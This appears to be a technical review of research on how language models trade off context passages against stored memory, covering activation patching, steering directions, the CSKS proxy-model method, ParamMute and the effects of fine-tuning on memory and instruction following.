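Two further tests show how well this ability transfers, the first by adding a step of reasoning. If a passage places London in France, and Tunis is in the same country as London, the answer from context is that Tunis is in France. Fine-tuned Llama and Gemma did slightly worse on these questions than on the originals, but Mistral's accuracy fell sharply, as did Llama's when it had only the ten examples.

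The second test uses arithmetic. The context might state that 5 = 9, and the question might ask for (5 + 1)/2. The answer from memory is 3, and the answer from context is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Pair accuracy fell substantially in all three models, whether they were fine-tuned or given ten examples. The models did better when the context gave the final answer, as in "(5 + 1)/2 = 7", than when it changed only one part, as in "5 + 1 = 8". Much of what they learned may therefore be when to copy an answer from the context, rather than how to reason from a premise that contradicts their memory.

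The wording used to signal the intent also mattered. In a second format, the prompt contained "Context weight: 1.00" or "Context weight: 0.00" instead of an instruction. Llama trained on these numbers also followed the verbal instructions, but Llama trained on verbal instructions did poorly with the numbers. Mistral had even more trouble with the numbers, and Gemma had less. An instruct model has already learned what "ignore the context" means, so it can apply its new skill to that wording, but little in ordinary text would teach it that a context weight of zero means the same thing.

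### Which layers make the choice?

Minder and colleagues used activation patching to find out how the fine-tuned Llama uses the intent. They ran the model on two prompts, a source and a target, that differed only in intent. During the target run, they replaced the outputs of some attention layers at the last token with those from the source run. If the model then gave the source's answer, those layers carried enough information to change the choice.

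A model with 32 layers has about 4.3 billion possible sets of layers, too many to try. The search therefore builds one set step by step:

1. Starting from the first layer, it patches more and more layers until the source's answer reaches a probability of 88% at some point inside the model.
2. It then drops layers from the start of this range for as long as the probability stays that high.
3. If the final output still doesn't favour the source's answer by 30 percentage points, it adds later layers where that answer's probability changes sharply.

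The probabilities inside the model come from a technique that uses the model itself to translate a layer's activity into a next-word prediction. The number of runs is proportional to the number of layers.

Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch Llama between the context's answer and its own, in either direction. These layers probably supply only the choice between the two answers, rather than the answer itself, because when the patch switched the model to the context, the context's answer remained improbable until after layer 24.

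Minder and colleagues then looked for the layers that supply the answers. This time both prompts had the same intent but different answers. For example, one asked for the capital of France and the other for the capital of Italy. The remembered answer and the context's answer depended on partly different layers, but switching either one required layer 24. They suggest that this layer loads one answer or the other, depending on the choice set in earlier layers. The stages overlap, because much of the remembered answer enters between layers 13 and 18, and some of those layers also set the choice.

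### A single direction

The choice between context and memory is binary, so Minder and colleagues suspected that one number could represent it. After layer 16, Llama's state at the last token is a list $h$ of 4,096 numbers. They looked for a direction $u$, a list of the same length with norm 1, such that the position of $h$ along $u$ determines which source the model uses.

The matrix $P = uu^{\top}$ extracts the part of $h$ that lies along $u$, and $I - P$ extracts everything else. The state in the target run is the sum of the two:

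$$h_t = (I-P)\,h_t + P\,h_t.$$

They replace only the part along $u$ with the corresponding part from the source run:

$$\tilde h_t = (I-P)\,h_t + P\,h_s.$$

If $u$ represents the intent, the model should now give the source's answer while everything else about the target prompt stays the same. They find $u$ by training it for this purpose. With the model's weights frozen, they minimise

$$J(P) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \tilde p\,(a_{s_n}\mid t_n; P, s_n),$$

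where $\tilde p$ is the patched model's probability for the source's answer $a_{s_n}$ when it reads the target prompt $t_n$. They use only pairs that the fine-tuned model already answers correctly under both intents.

Once they have $u$, they no longer need a source run. They can set the position along $u$ to a constant:

$$\tilde h = (I-P)\,h + c\,u.$$

For Llama, $c = 6$ selects the context and $c = -6$ selects memory. In an invented example with two numbers, $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the state is $h = (5, 0)$. The position of $h$ along $u$ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, so the part along $u$ is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) and the rest is (3.2, −2.4). Keeping the rest and setting the position to $c = 6$ gives (3.2, −2.4) + 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.8, 2.4). Setting it to $c = -6$ instead gives (−0.4, −7.2).

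Minder and colleagues then removed the written intent from the prompt and steered the model in this way. The fine-tuned Llama reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when it had the written intent and no steering. Steering with the same direction gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not been trained on the task, a pair accuracy of 73%, far above what it achieved from written instructions alone.

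Similar directions worked in Mistral and Gemma. The constants differ widely, from ±5 in Mistral to −100 and 150 in Gemma, so researchers have to choose them for each model.

### Does fine-tuning build a switch or set an existing one?

The 73% result is the strongest evidence that the switch existed before fine-tuning. That model had not been trained on the task, and Minder and colleagues didn't use it to find the direction, yet its later layers responded correctly to the direction. Without steering, it often failed to follow the written intent. It seems to have lacked a reliable connection between the instruction and the switch, and fine-tuning on 2,048 examples created that connection.

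Two other results support this account. When the prompt contained ten solved examples, steering along $u$ also worked in the base model, the version before instruction tuning. Its pair accuracy was higher than with written intents, and higher than the 83% of the steered fine-tuned model. The models that solved the task best also had the largest separation between their states along $u$ under the two written intents, with a correlation of 0.91 for Llama and above 0.87 for the other two families. This suggests that the models use the direction even without steering, although each correlation covers only a few versions of one model.

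Other results fit less well with the idea that fine-tuning just sets an existing switch. Steering the base model without examples gave a pair accuracy of zero, which Minder and colleagues attribute to its lack of training in following instructions. Fine-tuning the base model on the task should have solved that problem, but steering was still relatively ineffective. They suggest that the fine-tuned model's weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they found the direction. If so, fine-tuning can change how a model represents the choice between context and memory.

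Another reason for caution is that training finds $u$ by searching a 4,096-dimensional space for any direction that changes the answer, so $u$ could be a direction that the model doesn't normally use. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) applies the method to models that process images, where a picture conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. With no written intent, steering along one learned direction raised average pair accuracy over six models from 14.7% to 37.7%, while a random direction of matched size did not improve it. Because the direction was learned this way, the researchers conclude only that such a direction can control the choice, not that the original models could already be steered.

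One dimension may also be too few for related choices. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-3B chooses between what is true inside a described setting, such as a painting, and what is true outside it. Edits along single, hand-constructed directions worked no better than controls. A learned two-dimensional subspace gave nearly full control, and a four-dimensional one gave full control. These results don't contradict Minder and colleagues' finding, because their direction was learned, but they do show that a simple choice between two answers need not have a one-dimensional representation.

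Evidence from preference training also suggests that existing mechanisms account for part of the effect. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, a base model followed the context in 46.7% of 137 cases where the context conflicted with an answer it could give from memory. Steering the model along a single direction, with no training, raised this to 58.4%, and DPO raised it to 75.9%. Steering therefore recovered 40% of DPO's gain. The other 60% could come from changes that DPO made, or from existing mechanisms that a single direction can't reach. The experiment only moved the model towards its context, so it is weaker evidence about a switch that works both ways.

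Overall, the evidence suggests that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to connect an instruction to a mechanism it already learned in pretraining. This evidence is strongest for small models from 2024 and for questions whose answers the model can copy or recall directly. If the same holds for larger models, a small amount of fine-tuning should be enough to train them to use context or memory on request.

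### Two small models as a dial

Document quality varies by degree, so a two-way switch between context and memory can be too coarse. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* describes CSKS, a method that controls how much a large model relies on context. It uses two small fine-tuned models, one that follows the context and one that follows memory, and a number sets how strongly they adjust the large model.

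The researchers build both training sets from the same commonsense questions, each with one right and four wrong options. For the context-following model, they choose the wrong option least related to the right one, write a short passage that supports it and train the model to give and defend that option, so it learns to accept an implausible answer on little evidence. For the memory-following model, they choose the wrong option most closely related to the right one and support it with a long, detailed passage. They train this model to give the right answer and explain why the passage's answer is wrong, so it learns to resist a persuasive passage.

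To produce each token, all three models read the same prompt and score every possible next token. If $D_L$ is the large model's list of scores, $D_P$ the context-following model's and $D_N$ the memory-following model's, the next token comes from

$$\text{softmax}\big[D_L + \alpha\,(D_P - D_N)\big].$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. In an invented example, the large model gives "Paris" a score of 4 and "London" a score of 2. The small context-following model gives them 2 and 5, and the small memory-following model gives them 4 and 1. Subtracting the memory-following model's scores from the context-following model's scores gives −2 for "Paris" and +4 for "London".

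| $\alpha$ | Score of "Paris" | Score of "London" | Probability of "London" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 73% |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 98% |

The probabilities change smoothly with $\alpha$, but the CSKS experiments always take the most probable token, so in this example the answer switches from "Paris" to "London" when $\alpha$ passes one-third. The switch would happen at a higher value for a fact the large model was more certain of. The value of $\alpha$ therefore controls how many conflicts the model resolves by following the context, and each answer still comes from one source.

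### What the dial can do

The researchers tested CSKS on Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, using small models of 8 and 7 billion parameters from the same families. Every test question offered two options, the context's answer and the original one. Each question's difficulty, from 3 to 7, was the sum of three ranks: 1 or 2 for how far the context's answer was from the original, 1 or 2 for the length of the passage, and 1 to 3 for how often the subject appeared in a large collection of text. The sensitivity score is the total difficulty of the questions on which the model chose the context's answer, as a percentage of the maximum possible total.

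| Model | Questions | Unchanged | Instruction to follow context | CSKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | MuSiQue | 38.1 | 53.1 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | PopQA | 34.3 | 57.1 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MuSiQue | 42.6 | 52.3 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | PopQA | 43.6 | 54.6 | 92.2 |

CSKS moved both models further than a written instruction did, though for Llama on PopQA the instruction produced about 70% of the gain. The memory-following model was important to the method. With an untuned small model in its place, Llama scored 54.0 on MuSiQue, barely higher than with the instruction.

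Negative values of $\alpha$ have the opposite effect. At −2, the sensitivity score fell by 15.9 points for Llama and 32.8 for Qwen. Qwen's agreement with the context also rose steadily as $\alpha$ increased from −2 to 2 on DynamicQA, which includes questions about facts that have changed over time and facts on which reliable sources disagree.

A higher sensitivity score isn't always better, because the score gives extra credit for accepting absurd answers. In the hardest category, the new answer is the wrong type of thing, such as Michael Jackson as the capital of Afghanistan. Qwen chose such answers 24% of the time on MuSiQue before steering and 85% afterwards. That may suit a request to reason within a work of fiction, but it weakens a useful defence against corrupted documents. The model also can't point out the conflict, because the test only lets it choose between two answers.

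Strong steering in either direction made the large model somewhat less capable. On a selection of MMLU subjects, Qwen's average fell from 86.5% to 85.0% at $\alpha = -2$ and 83.1% at $\alpha = 2$. On questions that combine information from several sources, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 54.5% to 48.0% and 46.6% at the same values. With $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, scores on either test fell by about 2 points or less.

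CSKS also has to run two extra models for every token. For Qwen, extra models with 3 billion parameters worked about as well as those with 7 billion, but those with 0.5 billion had only a slight effect. CSKS can also adjust a model whose weights are private if the provider reveals some of its token probabilities. With access to only the five most probable tokens at each step, it raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on MuSiQue from 51.2 to 93.5 as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 2. By contrast, CK-PLUG, the method in *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), needs no training. It reweights a single model's predictions with and without the passage at tokens where the passage makes the model less confident.

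Whoever runs the model sets $\alpha$ outside the prompt, as they would the constant $c$ in the steering method of Minder and colleagues. This has a security advantage over writing the intent in the prompt. A forged document could contain a line telling the model to consider only the context, and a model trained to follow such lines might obey it, but the document can't change $\alpha$. The drawback is that users can't change $\alpha$ by typing a request unless the software translates the request into a setting.

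### What would it mean to rely on a document partly?

Minder and colleagues trained and tested their numerical format only with weights of 0 and 1, although it appears to allow values in between. Their data doesn't define a right answer for a prompt with "Context weight: 0.50", and pair accuracy can't be used to score it.

One possible definition is that the model should follow the context in half of all conflicts. A developer can approximate this with CSKS by adjusting $\alpha$ until the model does so on average. But the user would still have little idea which answer to expect to a single question. The same value of $\alpha$ also makes some models rely on the context more than others, so the developer has to calibrate it for each model.

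A more useful definition would treat the weight as the probability that the document is right, judged by its source alone. The formula for weighing a memory against a document then gives a target for each question. If the model's memory has a 98% chance of being right, as with the capital city in the earlier example, the model should keep its own answer at a weight of 0.95. It should switch at a weight of 0.99, because the document then has a 67% chance of being right even after the conflicting memory is taken into account. Training on these targets would require examples with many different weights and an estimate of how reliable each memory is.

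Testing partial reliance also requires a scoring method that treats answers from context and answers from memory alike. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a failed attempt to measure the effect of moving between two prompts that set different levels of reliance. The prompts led the model to write its answers in different formats, and the scoring program was more sensitive to one format than the other. For example, if a request for context produces the single word "Tunisia" and a request for memory produces a full sentence, a program that requires an exact match will mark the sentence wrong even when it contains the right answer. Any measured change in reliance would then partly reflect the change in format.

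## Does the trained behaviour carry over, and what does it cost?

Most tests of the trained models include only questions whose answers are stated in the passage. Many uses also require a model to combine the passage with facts from memory, which could become harder after it has been trained to follow the passage.

### Reasoning from a false premise

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* first tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Each prompt stated that one event causes another and then asked a yes-or-no question, so guessing would score 50%. The statement had one of four relations to what the model already knew:

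| Relation to memory | Statement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats it | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? |
| Adds to it | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? |
| Contradicts it | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain cause flooding? |

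The models scored at least 90% when the statement repeated their prior knowledge, 60% to 75% when it added to that knowledge, and close to 50% when it contradicted it. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples with written explanations raised its score on added information to about 90%, but barely raised its score on contradictions. Some of the intended answers are debatable. For example, someone who accepts that rain expands deserts could still doubt that it helps cacti.

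Commercial models also go through training that rewards factual answers, which could explain why they resist false premises. To remove this influence, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on an invented network of facts until the models could combine two facts to answer questions they hadn't seen. They then fine-tuned these models on equal numbers of three kinds of question. The table shows an example of each kind, using real places, and the answer a model would give if it just copied the last place in the premise.

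| What the premise changes | Question | Right answer | Copied answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first fact needed | If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? | Spanish | Spain |
| The second fact needed | If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | Italy | Italy |
| Neither | If New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | France | Canada |

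Early in fine-tuning, the model learned to copy, which works only for questions like the one about Italy. It later learned to combine a premise with remembered facts, but it didn't learn when to use a premise. It never did well on questions with an irrelevant premise, even though these made up a third of the training questions.

One reason may be that the model can't tell from the wording alone whether the premise matters. To treat the Italian and Canadian premises differently, it has to recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The irrelevant hints in SCOPE's training data were easier to recognise because they contained no answer.

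General forgetting doesn't explain the failure. The same kind of model reached 100% accuracy when fine-tuned to write out the intermediate step in ordinary two-fact questions. Mixing the false-premise questions into pretraining also worked, with accuracy close to 100% even on the weakest of the three kinds. A special token that marked these questions made learning faster. But the model kept training on the true facts during pretraining, so the benefit of mixing in the questions then may come from that repetition rather than from the earlier timing.

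The small models relied too much on the premise, while the commercial ones mostly relied too much on memory, so a developer can't assume that more training on false premises will correct both errors. Minder and colleagues' models, which had learned to choose a source on request, also did much worse when they had to calculate from a false premise.

### The same passage can help or harm

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the task while keeping the conflict the same. For each of six models, they found questions that the model answered the same way across several rewordings. They paired each question with a passage that agreed with that answer, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. For example, if the model answers that debris from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage attributes them to Mars's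 gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

A conflict between the passage and the model's memory made little difference when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage, but it lowered every model's accuracy when the task was to answer from the passage or from memory. When told to use its memory, GPT-5.2, from December 2025, answered 89.2% of questions correctly with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. Its memory also interfered with following the text. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on agreeing ones.

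Sun and colleagues didn't train any models, but they changed how persuasive the passages were. Adding an explanation of why the passage differed from the model's answer improved accuracy when the model had to use the passage and reduced it when the model had to use memory. Training that raises context reliance for every prompt is likely to have the same two effects. Repeating the passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation also improved accuracy when the model had to use the passage, and it reduced accuracy less when the model had to use memory.

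The questions came from datasets in which more than one answer can be acceptable, so the memory task measures whether a model keeps its own answer when told to, not whether that answer is true.

Conflicts can also affect the scoring. On 50 free-form answers, Cohen's kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human graders, compared with 0.90 among the human graders (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In one case, a passage recommended motor oil as a home treatment for toothache. GPT-4o marked a reply that repeated this as incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although the reply matched the expected answer. A judge that regularly did this would underestimate how well training had taught a model to follow false passages.

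### Do altered passages stand in for real conflicts?

In ordinary use, the document is often right and the model wrong. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* tested this with chat models from 2023. The researchers asked each question without a passage, selected the wrong answers that contradicted the original passage, and asked those questions again with the passage in the prompt. Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B repeated their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the dataset. Longpre and colleagues had found rates of up to 20% on Natural Questions and 75% on NewsQA with swapped passages.

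The studies differ in more than the realism of their documents. Longpre and colleagues tested older models they had fine-tuned on question answering. Choosing questions that a model gets wrong also tends to select weak memories, while a swapped passage usually contradicts a fact the model knows. The low rates therefore don't show that models readily give up a firm memory for a real document.

The models sometimes replaced a wrong answer with another wrong one. In about 21% of cases, Llama2-7B gave an answer that was neither its original one nor the correct one. It kept its original answer far less often.

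Tests with altered passages also miss one kind of error, where the model repeats the answer it gave without the passage, apparently because the passage mentions it. In one example, the question is who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. Without the passage, the model answers Beyoncé. The passage names Coldplay as the headline act and Beyoncé as a guest, but the model still answers Beyoncé. This error can't occur when software has replaced every mention of the model's original answer.

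The researchers tested this explanation by adding the model's wrong answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, this raised the rate at which Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer from 0.4% to 12.0%, and Mixtral's rate from 0.1% to 2.8%. Fine-tuning on the task reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

In *ParamMute*, Huang and colleagues applied the same training methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on both kinds of conflict. The real conflicts come from CoFaithfulQA, their benchmark of naturally occurring conflicts. The altered passages come from the simplest part of ConFiQA, the benchmark built for Context-DPO. The table shows how well replies matched the passage's answer ("context") and the remembered one ("memory"), in per cent. The CoFaithfulQA figures are averages over its six datasets.

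| Training | Real conflicts, context | Real conflicts, memory | Altered passages, context | Altered passages, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 10.9 | 26.2 | 38.5 |
| SFT | 67.8 | 6.8 | 78.0 | 5.0 |
| KAFT | 69.2 | 6.9 | 82.0 | 5.6 |
| Context-DPO | 65.6 | 7.0 | 81.8 | 6.2 |
| ParamMute | 69.5 | 6.2 | 81.2 | 3.7 |

Training raised scores by more than 50 points on altered passages but by only 2 to 6 on real conflicts, so a large gain on altered passages is a poor estimate of the benefit in ordinary use. Context-DPO nearly matched the best result on altered passages but was the weakest of the trained models on real conflicts. SFT did well on both, which is further evidence against Bi and colleagues' claim that it can't teach faithfulness.

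After training, most of the remaining errors on real conflicts matched neither the passage nor the model's memory. Some may be correct answers in different words, but the rest are probably reading errors, and making the model rely less on memory won't fix those.

Altered passages are still useful for testing whether a model will follow a document that contradicts a fact it has learned well. A true report of a country's new leader creates this kind of conflict if the leader changed after the model was trained. CoFaithfulQA probably contains few such cases because all six of its source datasets are older than the model. Most of its conflicts come from facts the model never learned properly.

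### A loss that rewards forgetting

ParamMute suppresses eight feed-forward layers before training. These are the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, and earlier research associates them with stored facts. Training without the suppression gave almost the same context score (69.47, compared with 69.54 with it), so the suppression mainly made answers from memory slightly less common.

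Part of the training loss compares the probability of the right answer $y$ with and without the passage $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KPO}} = \max\big(0,\ \gamma - \log P(y \mid q, c) + \log P(y \mid q)\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how much the passage should help. A model can lower this loss by giving the right answer a higher probability with the passage or a lower one without it. In an invented example with $\gamma = 1$, the right answer has a probability of 0.6 with the passage and 0.5 without it, so the loss is 0.82. If the probability without the passage drops to 0.2, the loss becomes zero, although the model answers no better than before with the passage and worse without it.

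After ParamMute, the perplexity of the right answer fell from 7.35 to 1.62 with the passage, but rose from 28 to an effectively infinite value without it. Huang and colleagues present this as evidence that the model now relies on its documents, but it also suggests that the model may do worse when retrieval fails. They measured perplexity on questions that the original model had answered wrongly, so the result doesn't show how much of its existing knowledge the model lost. A second term in the loss rewards right answers given with the passage, but neither term helps preserve the model's accuracy without one.

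### Relevant documents in training

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, found that fine-tuning harmed memory even without a loss of this kind. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on health, economics, law and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Every training question came with eight documents. To vary the documents' relevance, they drew none, four or all eight from the question's own subject and the rest from the other subjects.

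On new questions, models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer. This happened at every model size.

Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that a model has less reason to store information in its weights when the prompt already supplies it. They formalise this with the least information about a task that the weights must contain:

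$$\mathcal{I}_k(\rho) = \inf\, I(W;\tau) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathcal{R}_k \le \rho$$

Here $I(W;\tau)$ measures how much information the weights $W$ contain about the task $\tau$, and $\mathcal{R}_k$ is the model's average error with a context of size $k$. The formula gives $\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$, the smallest amount of information the weights must store to keep this error at or below $\rho$. They prove that for a longer context of size $m$, $\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$. The model never needs to store more with a longer context because it can always ignore the extra text. If the extra text is useful, the model may be able to store less.

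Neither the proof, which is only about what is possible, nor the fine-tuning results show that training finds the solution with the least stored information. The test questions were new, so many of their answers depended on facts from pretraining. A model that did worse without documents may still have stored those facts but used them less readily. Training with eight unrelated documents also gave models practice at ignoring text, which would help them when documents were misleading.

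Uzunoglu and colleagues looked more directly at which parts of the model change by measuring the gradients, the signals that determine how far training moves each weight. The feed-forward layers received smaller gradients relative to the attention layers when training used eight relevant documents than when it used none. The difference was statistically significant in 19 of 20 combinations of model and subject. Their account predicts this result because attention carries information from the documents to the answer.

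The researchers then trained three of the smaller models on relevant documents, updating only one kind of layer at a time. Updating only the feed-forward layers made models do better without documents and lose less accuracy when documents were misleading, while updating only attention made them do better with helpful documents but easier to mislead. This is stronger evidence than the gradients alone because the researchers controlled which layers changed. It also suggests that developers can influence how much a model relies on documents without changing the training data.

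The effect may begin before fine-tuning. Uzunoglu and colleagues pretrained models on the same amount of text from books but with context windows of different lengths. Accuracy on questions asked without a passage peaked with a window of about 2,048 tokens and declined with longer ones. The largest model had only 750 million parameters, so the best length could differ for current models.

### The same instructions with and without passages

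In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of 29,000 instruction-tuning examples, one with relevant passages and one without. They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as base models.

When the test included passages, the models trained with passages scored 5.5 points higher on average across 11 datasets than those trained without them. The gain was larger on a version of Natural Questions with conflicting passages, where training with passages raised Llama 3.1's score from 60.7% to 72.3%. When the test had no passages, the models trained with passages did worse than those trained without them.

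To see what the models had memorised, Lee and colleagues repeated the training with false answers. Models trained with passages that supported the false answers learned fewer of them, and kept more of their original knowledge, than models trained without passages. Context in training can therefore preserve a model's existing knowledge even as it makes the model less likely to rely on it. This may explain why Li and colleagues found so little memorisation after KAFT.

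The tendency to use supplied evidence also carried over to images. Lee and colleagues turned both versions of each language model into vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, using the same image training. GPT-4 rated their answers on LLaVA-Wild, a set of varied questions about pictures. The models first trained with text passages scored 18.1 points higher on average under a rubric that penalised invented details, and 8.8 points higher under the original rubric. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, they scored less than 1 point higher.

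For a single model, training on equal numbers of examples with and without passages gave the best balance. Using two models, and choosing between them by whether the prompt contained a passage, did slightly better, averaging 56.7 compared with 55.6 for the mixed model. A pair of LoRA adapters gave similar results and would avoid storing two full models. But choosing between models this way assumes that the passages are reliable, because a prompt with a false passage still goes to the model trained to depend on passages.

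### Does training on documents weaken instruction following?

*Dancing in Chains*, the 2024 study in which Vicuna-7B lost 37.9% of its instruction-following score, also tested the reverse order of training. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B, a 2023 base model, to answer from documents and then fine-tuned it on general instructions. The second stage raised its instruction-following score from 0.30 to 0.74 but lowered its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers from 0.82 to 0.55.

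Shorter replies account for some of Vicuna's loss, but not most of it. The target answers in Natural Questions average 6 tokens, compared with 305 in the instruction data. On one set of instructions, the score fell by 36.8% overall but by 22.0% among replies whose length had changed little.

Mixing general instructions into the training data avoided most of the loss. Vicuna's score fell from 0.79 to 0.49 after training on document tasks alone, but only to 0.75 with the mixture. Faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers was almost as high with the mixture (0.80) as without it (0.82).

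The researchers then used the mixed model to generate several replies to each training prompt, scored them for quality and faithfulness, and trained the model further on the best ones. After training on only 2,000 selected replies, instruction following reached 0.77 and faithfulness 0.92. The researchers used the same faithfulness measures to select the replies and to score the final model, so part of this improvement may come from fitting those measures.

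Lee and colleagues provide newer evidence that training on passages need not reduce general ability. On seven tests of common sense, science and language prediction, Llama 3.1 averaged 68.4% after training with passages and 68.2% without them. These tests don't rate open-ended replies, so they can't rule out a loss like Vicuna's. But Lee and colleagues added passages to ordinary instruction data instead of switching to short-answer datasets, so Vicuna's loss may have come more from the narrow tasks and short answers than from the use of documents. CANOE's experiment with a reward for short answers supports this explanation, since that training made a model summarise an article in two words.

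### What does the context add?

These studies seem to conflict with context-parametric inversion, in which a model's reliance on its context falls during instruction tuning. Lee and colleagues suggest that the earlier work used training data without external knowledge. This could explain why reliance fell in *Dancing in Chains*, which removed examples with context from its instruction data. But it can't fully explain the results of Goyal and colleagues, who saw reliance fall even when every training example included a context.

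Goyal and colleagues followed a single model through training, while Lee and colleagues and Uzunoglu and colleagues compared models trained on different data. A model trained with passages could become less reliant on its context after an early peak and still end up more reliant on it than a model trained without them.

The more important difference is probably how much information the contexts provide that the model hasn't memorised. When Goyal and colleagues removed the examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without context, reliance on context barely fell. MMLU-Pro questions are difficult for small models, so relevant documents probably supply information missing from memory. Unrelated documents don't, and training with them increases reliance on memory. In both cases, training strengthens reliance on the source that better predicts the target answer.

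Another experiment by Uzunoglu and colleagues suggests that even useful context doesn't always displace what a model learns in its weights. They trained very small models on four artificial tasks, with solved examples in each prompt. With more examples, the models relied on them more for simple operations on bits and strings, but not for modular arithmetic. For a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, their reliance changed only with the longest prompts. The researchers propose that models rely on the examples only when doing so is easier than learning the rule.

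A developer could estimate what a passage adds to a training example by comparing the probability of the target with and without it:

$$\Delta = \log P(y \mid q, c) - \log P(y \mid q)$$

If the probabilities with and without the passage are 0.8 and 0.7, $\Delta$ is 0.13 and the passage adds little. If they are 0.8 and 0.01, $\Delta$ is 4.38 and the model needs the passage. ParamMute's loss increases $\Delta$ during training, which can damage the model's memory. Using $\Delta$ to select examples before training would avoid directly training the model to forget, although it might still come to depend on its documents.

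None of these studies sorted its training data this way. A direct test would train one model on the examples with the highest values of $\Delta$ and another on those with the lowest, with the same number of examples, passages of similar length and the same kinds of task. If this explanation is right, the first model should rely more on its context than the second, even though both saw a passage with every question.
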